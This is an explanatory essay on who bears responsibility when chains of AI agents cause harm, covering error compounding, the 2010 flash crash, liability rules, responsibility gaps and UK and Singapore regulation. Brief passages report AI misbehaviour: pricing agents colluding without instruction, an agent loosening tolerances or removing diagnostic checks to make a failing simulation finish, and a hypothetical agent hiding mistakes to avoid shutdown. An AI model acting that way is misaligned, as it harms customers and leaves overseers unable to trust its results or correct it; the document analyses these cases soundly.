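A chain can fail far more often than any of its owners would accept, even if they all meet their targets. Suppose an order passes through five agents that belong to five companies. Each agent is right 99% of the time, and each owner has agreed to tolerate a 1% error rate. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the order, the chance of failure is:

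1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

Suppose five agents with different owners handle each order in turn, and each meets a target of 99% accuracy. If their errors are independent and any error makes the order fail, about 490 of 10,000 orders would fail, although each owner would record only about 100 errors and could truthfully report meeting the target. With 20 such agents, about 18% of orders would fail. To keep the five-agent chain's failure rate at 1%, each agent would have to be right about 99.8% of the time. An owner has little reason to pay for that unless somebody sets a target for the whole chain.

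Agents at different companies may well make correlated errors, because they can use the same model or read the same data. In 2025, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Suppose instead that half of each agent's errors come from a shared cause that affects all five agents at once, such as a faulty model update, and that the other half remain independent. The table compares this case with the two extremes.

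| | Independent errors | Half from a shared cause | All from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one agent fails | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1% |
| Two particular agents both fail | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
| All five fail | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |

Correlated errors make the chain fail less often, because several errors fall on the same order. But they also make agents much worse at checking each other. If the supplier's agent checks the distributor's orders, it misses one in 100 bad orders when the agents' errors are independent and about half when half of their errors are shared. Failures also come in clusters, so a bad update could hit many companies on the same night. Tomašev and colleagues call heavy dependence on a few models a "cognitive monoculture" and warn that it could cause cascading failures.

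### When no agent makes an error

In a chain like this, an investigator with enough records can trace the harm back to a mistake, such as the figure of 12 pumps, that other agents passed along. Other harms arise only from the way agents interact.

Suppose the 1,500-pump order leads the supplier's agent to quote a delivery time of three weeks instead of one. Ten other distributors each sell 20 pumps a week, and their agents keep enough stock to cover the delivery time. Each agent raises its stock target from 20 pumps to 60 and orders 40 more. The supplier now has orders for 400 extra pumps, although household demand has not changed. Its agent therefore quotes an even longer delivery time, and the distributors' agents order more again.

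Each of the ten agents follows a sensible rule and has correct information, so making them more accurate wouldn't help. Somebody would have to notice the total of all their orders and change how the agents respond to it, but each owner sees only their own company's orders.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Financial markets had a severe case of this problem long before language-model agents existed. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published joint findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account at length.

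At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They then rapidly resold contracts to each other, which the official report called a "hot potato" effect, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

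By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders in the futures market had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped futures trading for five seconds. Prices steadied afterwards and began to recover, but the disruption had spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at least 60% above or below the shares' 2:40 prices.

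Precautions at individual firms made the 2010 flash crash worse. Berman (2010) reports in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that many trading firms told the SEC's investigators they had stopped or reduced trading because they had reached their own risk limits or no longer trusted the prices on their screens. Each halt protected the firm that made it, but when many firms halted at different times, too few buyers remained. Regulators responded with a common rule that paused trading in a share if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes.

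The investigation was also much harder where several organisations held the data. The CFTC assembled the futures records in a few weeks because all the trading took place on one exchange. The SEC needed three months for the share records because every exchange had its own formats and databases. Companies whose agents buy pumps from each other have no common exchange and usually no regulator with the power to collect everyone's records.

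Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted the official explanation. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour when prices fell. They also found that the combined net holdings of these firms and similar intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the futures market, including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty, but experts dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash.

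Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades under rules their members had already accepted, without first deciding who was to blame. The distributor and its supplier could agree on a similar rule, such as a right to cancel, by noon the next day, any automated order more than five times the usual size.

### Agents that use language models

Unlike the trading programs of 2010, which followed fixed rules, agents built on language models can develop harmful patterns that appear nowhere in their instructions. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) summarises a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues that identifies three ways groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In conflict, the agents' goals clash. In collusion, agents cooperate at someone else's expense.

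In a 2024 experiment, the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found something like collusion among language models that set prices in a simulated market. The models soon charged more than they would have under normal competition, although nobody had told them to collude. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged. An owner who reviewed only their own agent's instructions could easily miss the collusion, while customers of every company paid the higher prices. The market was simulated, so the result doesn't show how common such pricing is in business.

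In the staged test by Shapira and colleagues, people generally treated an agent's owner as responsible, but the researchers conclude that responsibility becomes hard to assign when agents trigger each other's actions.

### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a person who gives an agent a task can't reasonably audit every sub-agent further down the chain. Under ordinary contracts, responsibility would move back up one link at a time. If a haulier loses the pumps, the distributor claims from the supplier, who claims from the haulier.

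They propose adding "liability firebreaks" at points agreed in advance. At a firebreak, an agent must do one of two things:

- accept full liability for everything that happens downstream, so that the user doesn't have to pursue anyone else
- stop and ask the human principal, the person whose authority it is using, for fresh authority

The proposal calls for stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions such as payments. An agent has no money, so in practice a company has to accept the liability. The proposal is only a concept and has not been tested.

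A firebreak at 02:10 would have helped if the stock agent had stopped before giving up the right to return the pumps. The request would have waited until seven for the operations manager, though the distributor might have lost the discount. The first option would have achieved nothing here, because the stock agent belongs to the distributor, which would have been insuring itself.

To protect the distributor, another company, such as the platform provider, would have to accept the liability. If the provider charges £200 a month, a single £90,000 claim equals more than 37 years of fees. Even if the distributor resells the surplus pumps and claims only £20,000, the claim equals more than eight years of fees. The provider could instead charge per order. If one order in 10,000 causes a £20,000 loss, the average cost is £2 an order, which many customers would probably pay.

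That price is sound only if failures are mostly independent. If a faulty model update causes the same loss for 1,000 customers on one night, the provider owes £20 million. A large technology company could pay that, but a small one would probably go bankrupt, leaving its customers without protection.

The supplier received the £90,000, so it has money, but it has little reason to insure customers against their own mistakes. It might more readily agree to wait for a person to confirm very large orders, which would be a small burden and could prevent a dispute.

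Most companies would therefore probably have their agents stop and ask a person, but the delays add up if this happens at every link in the chain. If each of five agents independently stops on 2% of orders, nearly 10% of orders will wait for at least one person. Frequent requests also encourage people to approve out of habit. Having agents stop at a few points, before irreversible steps, would be more realistic than having them stop at every handover.

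Firebreaks offer much less protection against harm that arises from interaction between agents. In the delivery example, none of the ten distributors gave another a task, so none is downstream of another. Each could accept liability for its own chain and still not cover the shortage they created together.

### Dividing the loss between companies

Companies usually divide losses by contract. Suppose the software firm admits that its figure was wrong, but its contract limits its liability to a year's fees of £6,000. The distributor then bears the remaining £14,000 of its £20,000 loss. In a longer chain of companies, every contract may have such a limit, and if a company in the middle goes bankrupt, the others may have no one to claim from.

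*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests placing responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control a risk. An agent's provider would answer mainly for actions outside the agent's permissions and for unsafe automation under its control. The platform the agent acts on would answer for lapses such as careless authentication. The account holder would answer for fraudulent instructions or deliberate misuse.

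The pump order doesn't clearly fit any of them. It was within the stock agent's permissions, the supplier had identified the agent correctly, and nobody at the distributor had acted dishonestly. The closest match is "unsafe automation", but the provider would reply that the distributor should have set a limit. A contract for agents therefore needs to cover honest mistakes within an agent's authority, for example by stating who pays when an agent acts on false data.

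No standard way of assigning responsibility exists yet. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks its readers to draft a provision for India that would divide liability along a delegation chain.

### Why outsiders can ignore those contracts

A contract generally imposes duties only on the parties that agreed to it. The distributor and its software firm can agree that the firm pays no more than £6,000, but that limit doesn't reduce what either owes to anyone outside the contract.

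In the earlier example, a neighbour's flat was ruined after an agent turned off the heating upstairs. Suppose the agent relied on a forecast that a weather data firm had prepared carelessly, the platform provider carelessly failed to apply a frost limit, and the distributor never tested the agent in cold weather. The damage is £50,000, and a court finds the distributor 50% responsible, the weather firm 30% and the platform provider 20%.

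Many legal systems, including England's, apply joint and several liability when several wrongdoers cause the same damage. The neighbour can then recover the full £50,000 from any one of them, and the company that pays can seek contributions from the others. Some places, including many US states, limit this rule and may require each company to pay only its own share. The difference is important if the weather firm is bankrupt:

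| Rule | Distributor pays | Platform provider pays | Neighbour bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | About £35,700 | About £14,300 | Nothing |
| Each pays only its own share | £25,000 | £10,000 | £15,000 |

The first row assumes that the two solvent companies split the missing £15,000 in proportion to their shares. Critics of joint liability object that a wealthy company can have to pay for damage that was mostly someone else's fault. Such a company might refuse to let its agents deal with small firms. But the distributor could choose its weather firm, check its finances and ask for security, while the neighbour could do none of these things. It therefore seems fairer for the companies to bear the risk that one of them can't pay.

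The EU's new product liability directive makes companies jointly liable when more than one is responsible for the same damage, and they can't use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person.

Joint liability in negligence still requires the victim to show that at least one company was careless. An installer who lost work in the pump shortage would have to sue ten distributors, each of which could show that its agent had applied a sensible rule to correct information.

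## Is it fair to blame the named owner?

A court can divide a loss between companies without deciding whether any person deserves blame, but an employer considering disciplining an agent's owner has to decide that. The distributor would have to decide whether the operations manager deserves blame for an order the stock agent placed while the manager was asleep. A well-known argument in philosophy implies that neither the manager nor anyone else does.

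### The responsibility gap argument

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn would cause harms that nobody could fairly be blamed for. With ordinary machines, he wrote, people are responsible for what they control. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

Learning machines upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias therefore thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for what the lift did.

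Applied to the pump order, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for an event only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The operations manager did not know about the order and had no control over it.
3. Nobody else knew about the order or controlled it either.
4. So nobody deserves blame for the order.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows, and the premises seem to fit background agents well. Matthias noted that software agents act outside their creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may learn of a fault only much later. He also rejected having an expert check every decision, because if a company could supply an expert for every machine, nobody would need the machine. Similarly, Chai and Railton (2025) argue in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people have less control over current systems as those systems become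 able to do more independently.

But the machines that worried Matthias most keep learning while they work, whereas the model behind a business agent usually stays the same until its provider updates it. The deployer can therefore test it before using it. Tests miss rare failures, but they make it harder to claim that nobody could have known how the agent might behave.

### What the owner could have known

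Blame doesn't normally require knowing that a particular harm will happen. A driver who turns without looking doesn't know a cyclist is there, and deserves blame for not checking. According to *Find the Gap* (2024), people routinely hold each other responsible for actions taken with incomplete knowledge and control. If any gap in knowledge or control removed responsibility, people would be responsible for very little.

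The first premise should therefore say that the person knew, or should have known, about the risk. As in negligence law, foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough. In this case, that means foreseeing that an agent with no order limit might one day order far too many items.

Matthias answered that a manufacturer may know how often its lifts perform well, but that such statistics don't help assign responsibility because they don't guarantee that a particular lift will work. Yet someone who knows that one order in 1,000 goes badly wrong knows enough to set a maximum, even though the failure rate doesn't predict which order it will be.

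### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

The manager had no control over the agent at 02:10, but may have had plenty six months earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people still blame the driver for deciding to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing. The pump order traces back to the decision to let the agent buy without a limit, or to trust a single stock feed.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) applies the same reasoning to a car company. A manager can deserve blame for putting a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. Matthias treated unpredictability as an excuse, but here it is part of the reason to blame the manager. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) adds that calling an agent "autonomous" draws attention away from such choices. If an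 agent deletes a company's live system, one person defined the permissions that allowed the deletion and another authorised the agent's use.

This is a good reply to Matthias, but it doesn't show that whoever made the earlier choice was at fault. Every bridge that has collapsed was built because someone decided to build it, and not all of those people were careless. To blame the manager for an earlier choice, the distributor would have to show that the manager made it, that this kind of harm was foreseeable, and that a reasonable alternative existed. A cap of 300 pumps was an easy alternative. But if the technical team controlled the settings, responsibility traces back to that team, or to whoever made the manager the owner without giving them access to the settings.

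Matthias accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but called this "a different point". It is the main point in the case of the pump order, because there was no limit to stop one wrong figure from leading to a £90,000 purchase.

### Does the gap exist at all?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates cases where somebody should be blamed but nobody is responsible. The philosopher John Danaher summarises the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*: either responsibility for the harm leads back to people, or it doesn't and it is a mistake to demand somebody to blame.

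The logic is sound, but it doesn't solve the practical problems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that staff have less reason to be careful if they can regularly escape blame. People who have suffered harm may also look for a scapegoat, and telling them that their demand is mistaken probably won't stop them.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that responsibility gaps exist but see nothing new in them. A bridge can collapse even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. They would treat AI the same way, provided its makers keep the risk as low as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they object that engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge involves, while the equivalent for AI is still in dispute. If technical experts settle that dispute alone, the people who might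 deserve blame will set the standard for blame. Courts faced a similar problem with medical negligence and became less willing to rely only on what doctors considered acceptable.

The responsibility gap is probably real but much smaller than Matthias thought. It remains when people have tested an agent, limited it and watched its results, and a rare failure still happens. The pump order isn't such a case, because nobody had set a maximum quantity. At most, the fault may be spread over so many people that no one's share seems to match the harm.

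### Blame is one of four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the debate has concentrated too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An agent fails in a way that no reasonable test would have found |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to each other | The manager can't tell colleagues how the agent came to give up the right of return |
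| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public body's decisions | A benefits office relies on a contractor that won't disclose how its agent works |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to fulfil it | Everyone at the distributor assumes that a colleague has set the limits |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. A fund that compensates victims regardless of fault would pay for the neighbour's ruined flat, but it might not give anyone a reason to prevent the next burst pipe. A model that engineers can interpret does little to help the neighbour if no one has a duty to interpret it.

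Naming an owner helps most with active responsibility, because that person can no longer assume somebody else is dealing with the agent. It helps much less with explanation unless the owner also gets the records. It can't close a true culpability gap, because an innocent person doesn't become guilty by being listed in a register.

### Meaningful human control

As a way to address all four gaps, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven, which has two conditions:

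- Tracking: the whole system, including its people and procedures, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts.
- Tracing: for each relevant action, at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands what it can and can't do. The same person also recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour, and is able to live up to that role.

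The second condition takes its name from the argument about drunk drivers, but it requires the organisation to make sure there is a responsible person before an accident happens, rather than search for one afterwards.

Neither condition requires anyone to be watching. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some systems, such as a self-driving car in its own lane with clear signs, could run without supervision and remain under meaningful human control. This makes the idea more useful for background agents than requiring a person to approve each step, which few owners could do well.

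The stock agent failed the tracking condition because its purchase reflected neither the distributor's wish for enough pumps to meet demand nor the fact that 1,200 were already in the warehouse. Comparing the stock figure with recent sales would have improved tracking, even while everyone was asleep.

Whether the arrangement met the tracing condition depends on who knew what. Suppose the manager understood the purchasing budget but not how the agent handled a faulty feed, while the engineers understood the agent but thought of purchasing as somebody else's job. Together they had everything the condition requires, but no single person had all of it. Training the manager and giving them access to the settings might have changed this, but adding their name to a register would not have.

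The conditions are still rather vague. The original definitions depend heavily on words such as "sufficient" and "relevant", so two companies could easily disagree about how much an owner has to understand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci leave it to future research to show how far the approach closes the gaps in practice.

### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that somebody gets blame they don't deserve. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the image for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

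Her first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. But the control room had no direct display of the water level they needed to know, and managers had tolerated clogged filters for weeks. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline.

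The second is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The aircraft's angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. Most American coverage focused on the pilots, who had less than four and a half minutes to work out what was happening.

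In the third case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would also blame Uber for choosing to test unready features on public roads, and the Arizona authorities for allowing the tests in order to attract technology companies.

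Elish doesn't deny that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, or that the safety driver may have been watching a video. She objects that public attention stopped at the last person to touch the controls. Three famous accidents can't show how often this happens, and she includes a case in which it didn't. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months on them and found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that a crumple zone is most likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident.

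### Does naming an owner create a crumple zone?

A register of owners could certainly lead to misplaced blame, because it supplies a name before anyone has investigated, which is when Elish thinks misplaced blame is most likely. The owner of a background agent is also further removed from its actions than any pilot is from the plane's. Amazon's explanation of its cloud outage as "user error" shows how readily a company can blame a person's settings.

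But the owner has much more time to act than the people in Elish's cases did. The Air France crew had to understand a failing system within minutes, at night, with alarms sounding. The operations manager had months of ordinary working days in which to cap the stock agent's orders. That gave the manager more control than the pilots ever had, provided the manager could change the cap. If only the technical team could change it, the manager had less control than the pilots, and being named the owner meant little more than taking the blame.

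Before anything goes wrong, a company can test whether the named owner is able to control the agent. It can ask the owner to lower the agent's spending limit and pause the agent for an hour, then see whether the owner can do both without anyone else's permission. An owner who can't because they lack access shouldn't be the one disciplined for a missing limit.

### What the threat of a sanction can do

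Defenders of named ownership can reply that a person with something to lose will take more care, and that outsiders will have someone to ask. DeBardeleben argues that the owner has to be a person because someone who may lose a job or a professional licence knows this before acting, and that affects what they do. An AI agent has no such stake, a mismatch DeBardeleben calls "accountability asymmetry".

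DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the program to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing a diagnostic check, but either change might hide a real error. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk their reputation, while the agent has none to risk. Being able to predict consequences doesn't make up for this. If the agent is rewarded for finishing, it may take a shortcut even when it predicts that the shortcut will hide a fault.

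One objection DeBardeleben considers is that future AI systems might care about their own survival or reputation, so threats would work on them. This is possible, but an agent that wanted to avoid being switched off would also have a reason to hide its mistakes. Trying to make AI systems punishable could therefore make them harder to control.

Another objection is that nobody expects an autopilot to fear punishment, because the law already holds companies responsible for their machines. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but points out that a later penalty doesn't stop the agent while it is acting. Fear of liability has to lead the company to set permissions, checks and limits before the agent acts. A critic could call this ordinary operational safety under a new name, and DeBardeleben concedes that the criticism has merit.

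Another difficulty, which DeBardeleben treats only briefly, is that training can make a model less likely to take harmful shortcuts. Deterrence is mostly meant to prevent harm too, so if training worked well enough, it would hardly matter that the model had nothing to lose. Current training methods are too unreliable for a deployer to depend on them alone.

The threat of discipline can't influence the stock agent at 02:10, but it can influence the manager who decides in March whether to set a cap. This asymmetry supports naming an owner, but only for decisions that the owner makes. If the manager has no such decision to make, the threat can only encourage them to refuse the role or keep quiet about problems.

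### Three owners

If the pump order had happened under three different managers, the register would contain the same sort of entry for each, but they wouldn't deserve the same treatment.

The first manager had owned the agent for a year and never looked at its records. Twice that spring, it had ordered three times as many valves as the warehouse needed, and staff had quietly sent them back. Anyone who read the records for fifteen minutes a week would have noticed this. The manager should have known about the risk and could have set a limit, so blame is fair. If the records had shown nothing unusual, the neglect would still have been a fault, but it would have made no difference to the order. The company could then fairly discipline the manager for not checking, but not for the loss of £90,000. And if the company had given the manager 40 agents and no time to look after them, much of the blame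 would belong to whoever arranged that.

Another manager inherited the agent a week before the order. Tracing the order leads to the predecessor's choices and to whoever transferred the agent without reviewing it. A week is long enough to ask whether there is a spending cap, but probably not to find out that the stock feed is unreliable. This manager deserves little or no blame, unless they signed a false statement that they had reviewed the permissions. Being new becomes a weaker excuse with each month in the job.

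The last manager had asked in writing for a cap of 300 pumps, but a director refused because the agent might miss bulk discounts. The manager knew about the risk but could not impose the cap. The director could, and knew about the risk from the manager's warning, so the blame shifts to the director. It would not shift if the manager had warned only that AI can be risky, because the director would have had nothing specific to act on.

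But being overruled isn't always a complete excuse. If the manager could have paused the agent, blame depends on whether the danger was serious enough to justify defying a director. The risk of surplus pumps wasn't. If the agent might have turned off the heating in people's homes during a frost, the manager should at least have gone over the director's head or refused to remain the owner.

### When a duty to explain is fair without blame

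The manager who inherited the agent and the one whose director overruled them may deserve no blame, but the installation firm waiting for its pumps can still reasonably ask them what happened. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, defends a duty to answer in such cases, using the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who has done nothing wrong but runs over a child. Most people would be appalled if the driver called it bad luck and walked away. Kiener thinks the driver owes the family an answer, though it may be as short as "I did my best, but I failed", with an account of the circumstances.

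On this view, a person has to answer for a harm if they contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they weren't at fault. Several people can therefore owe an explanation at once, and one person's duty doesn't reduce another's. The engineers who set up the stock agent would have to answer for their part even though the register names only the manager.

Many philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which the lorry accident did not. Kiener admits that the argument for the wider duty isn't conclusive. The argument also fits rather badly with the case of the manager who had just inherited the agent, because that manager had done almost nothing to cause the order.

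A named owner's duty to explain can rest on simpler ground, because the owner took on a role that includes explaining. That makes the duty fair if:

- the owner knew what the role involved and was free to decline it
- the owner can see the records and question the people who built and ran the agent
- "I don't know, but the technical team does" counts as an answer when it is true
- giving an explanation doesn't automatically lead to discipline

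The last of these is easy to neglect. An owner who expects punishment whatever the facts has every reason to prepare a defence instead.

The duty also has to be limited to what a person can know. It is fair to expect the manager to find out what the agent was for, which limits it had, who chose them and what has changed since, but not to explain why the model produced the number 1,500, which even its developer may be unable to do. For the installation firm, an honest answer might be that the agent acted on a wrong stock figure, that nobody had set a maximum order, and that the company has now set one.

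## What could support or replace the named owner?

The operations manager can tell the installation firm what went wrong, but can't pay for the late pumps and may have no say over the company's other agents. Other arrangements rely on more senior people, the company's money or an outside body. Some already operate in banking and motor insurance, and others are only proposals.

### Senior managers in UK finance

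After the 2008 financial crisis, UK regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers because committees had made the decisions. A parliamentary commission called this an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility", according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The UK responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) extended it to insurers in 2018 and to about 48,000 other firms in 2019.

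Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that defines their part of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in that part, the regulator can act against the manager for not taking the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Conduct rules also require the manager to take reasonable steps to keep that part of the business under effective control. Harm alone is not enough for a penalty, because the test is whether the manager took reasonable precautions.

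The regulators have decided against creating a separate senior post for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall mainly on the heads of operations and risk, but thinks other senior managers couldn't avoid responsibility by pointing to them. If an agent handles customer complaints, the manager in charge of complaints would have to answer for it too.

A 2018 failure at the bank TSB gives an idea of what reasonable steps involve. A failed move to a new computer system locked many customers out of their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for relying on a supplier's assurances without making sure that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that an agent is safe could be making the same mistake.

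The law firm Addleshaw Goddard imagines a harder case, in which a manager approves an AI tool after good test results and a warning that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the wait for a decision from a month to two days. Outcomes stay the same for 95% of customers, but the tool fails badly for the other 5%. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that the manager isn't personally to blame, but calls the matter arguable under the present rules. Blame should depend on whether the manager watched the results and stopped the tool once the failures appeared.

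Regulators have rarely used these powers. By September 2020, the FCA had opened 34 investigations that involved senior managers. *A View From The Exchange*, by the law firm Ashurst, reports that 21 such investigations were open at the end of October 2024, and that the FCA had started only one that year, compared with 11 in 2023. Neither regulator had ever penalised anyone under the duty to prevent breaches in their own area. When the PRA fined the former head of Wyelands Bank £118,808 under the conduct rules, the legal news site JD Supra counted only three successful actions against senior managers under those rules since 2016. Ashurst calls the regime a "damp squib" on enforcement, although it accepts that many firms credit the regime with better oversight. The figures don't show whether penalties are rare because managers behave well or because regulators don't pursue them.

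In January 2026, Regulation Tomorrow reports, the House of Commons Treasury Committee told the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on what it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed in October with examples of good and poor practice. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complained that these examples explained little about what the regulator expects. In November the FCA published a page on agents, which reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Managers can now tell who will have to answer, but they still need to know how much testing and monitoring is enough.

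A senior manager can pay for night staff, demand records from every team and overrule a sales director, which the owner of one agent usually can't do. If the company whose manager asked for a cap of 300 pumps were a bank, the director who refused might be a senior manager, and the written warning would then be evidence that the director had not taken reasonable steps. But someone responsible for hundreds of agents won't know that one of them depends on a single stock feed. The two roles therefore work best together, with the owner looking after the agent and the senior manager answering for whether the owner has the time and access to do it. No law requires this of a company that sells heating pumps, but it could appoint a director to the same role.

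### Singapore's guidelines for financial firms

MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Boards and senior managers should oversee AI risks, and it should be clear who is accountable for what. Firms are also accountable for AI that other companies develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank therefore couldn't just blame its software vendor when a customer complains.

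According to Digital Policy Alert, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027, and those on AI life cycle controls start a year later. MAS guidelines aren't law, but ignoring them can count against a firm when the regulator assesses it. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents. Until then, each firm has to work out for itself how "clear accountabilities" apply to an agent that runs at night.

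### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the neighbour whose flat was ruined when an agent turned off the heating upstairs would only have to prove that the agent caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. Missing test results and deleted logs, which can defeat a negligence claim, would matter much less. EU law already has a similar rule for defective products, but the victim must still prove the product was defective.

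In 2020, the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, with caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. "Operator" included both the business using a system and a company that provided essential ongoing support for it. The European Commission never proposed such a law. In the United States, the law professor Gabriel Weil has argued since 2024 for strict liability for harm from advanced AI, because developers would otherwise impose risks on people who never agreed to them.

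The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability affects how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. In the earlier example, the heating agent would cause about £5,000 of damage in an average winter. Suppose a frost rule that costs £500 a winter cuts the average damage to £500. If the agent saves the distributor £800 a winter in running costs, the company's accounts look like this:

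| Each winter | Liable only if careless | Strictly liable |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from the agent | £800 | £800 |
| Cost of the frost rule | £500 | £500 |
| Average damages the company pays | £0 | £500 |
| Gain or loss from running the agent | £300 gain | £200 loss |

The company has a reason to adopt the frost rule under either kind of liability. But if it is liable only for carelessness, it will keep running an agent that costs more than it saves, because the neighbours bear the rest of the cost. Strict liability leads it to switch the agent off. Strict liability can also end useful work if most of the benefit goes to other people. If customers also saved £1,000 on their bills and paid the distributor nothing for it, switching off the agent would be a loss overall.

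In 1987 the lawyer George Priest argued more broadly that expanding product liability had forced companies to sell a kind of insurance with everything they made, and that the cost had driven some useful services off the market. Going to court is also an expensive way to get money to victims. These costs are a good reason to limit strict liability to injury and property damage, and to leave commercial disputes such as the pump order to contracts.

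A law would have to specify in advance who pays. The deployer sets the agent's limits and is usually easier for a victim to find, while the provider can correct a faulty model for thousands of customers at once. Under Great Britain's rules for self-driving cars, the car's insurer pays the victim, then claims from the manufacturer if the manufacturer was at fault. A similar arrangement could work for agents, with deployers paying victims and then claiming from providers who were at fault, unless their contracts rule that out.

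Strict liability does little to make companies explain what went wrong. A company that has to pay whether or not it was at fault can settle quickly and never reveal what its tests found. That suits a victim who only wants the money, but the next victim may need those findings.

### Compulsory insurance

Supporters of strict liability often want compulsory insurance as well, because a bankrupt deployer could pay little or nothing in damages. Most countries require drivers to have liability insurance for the same reason.

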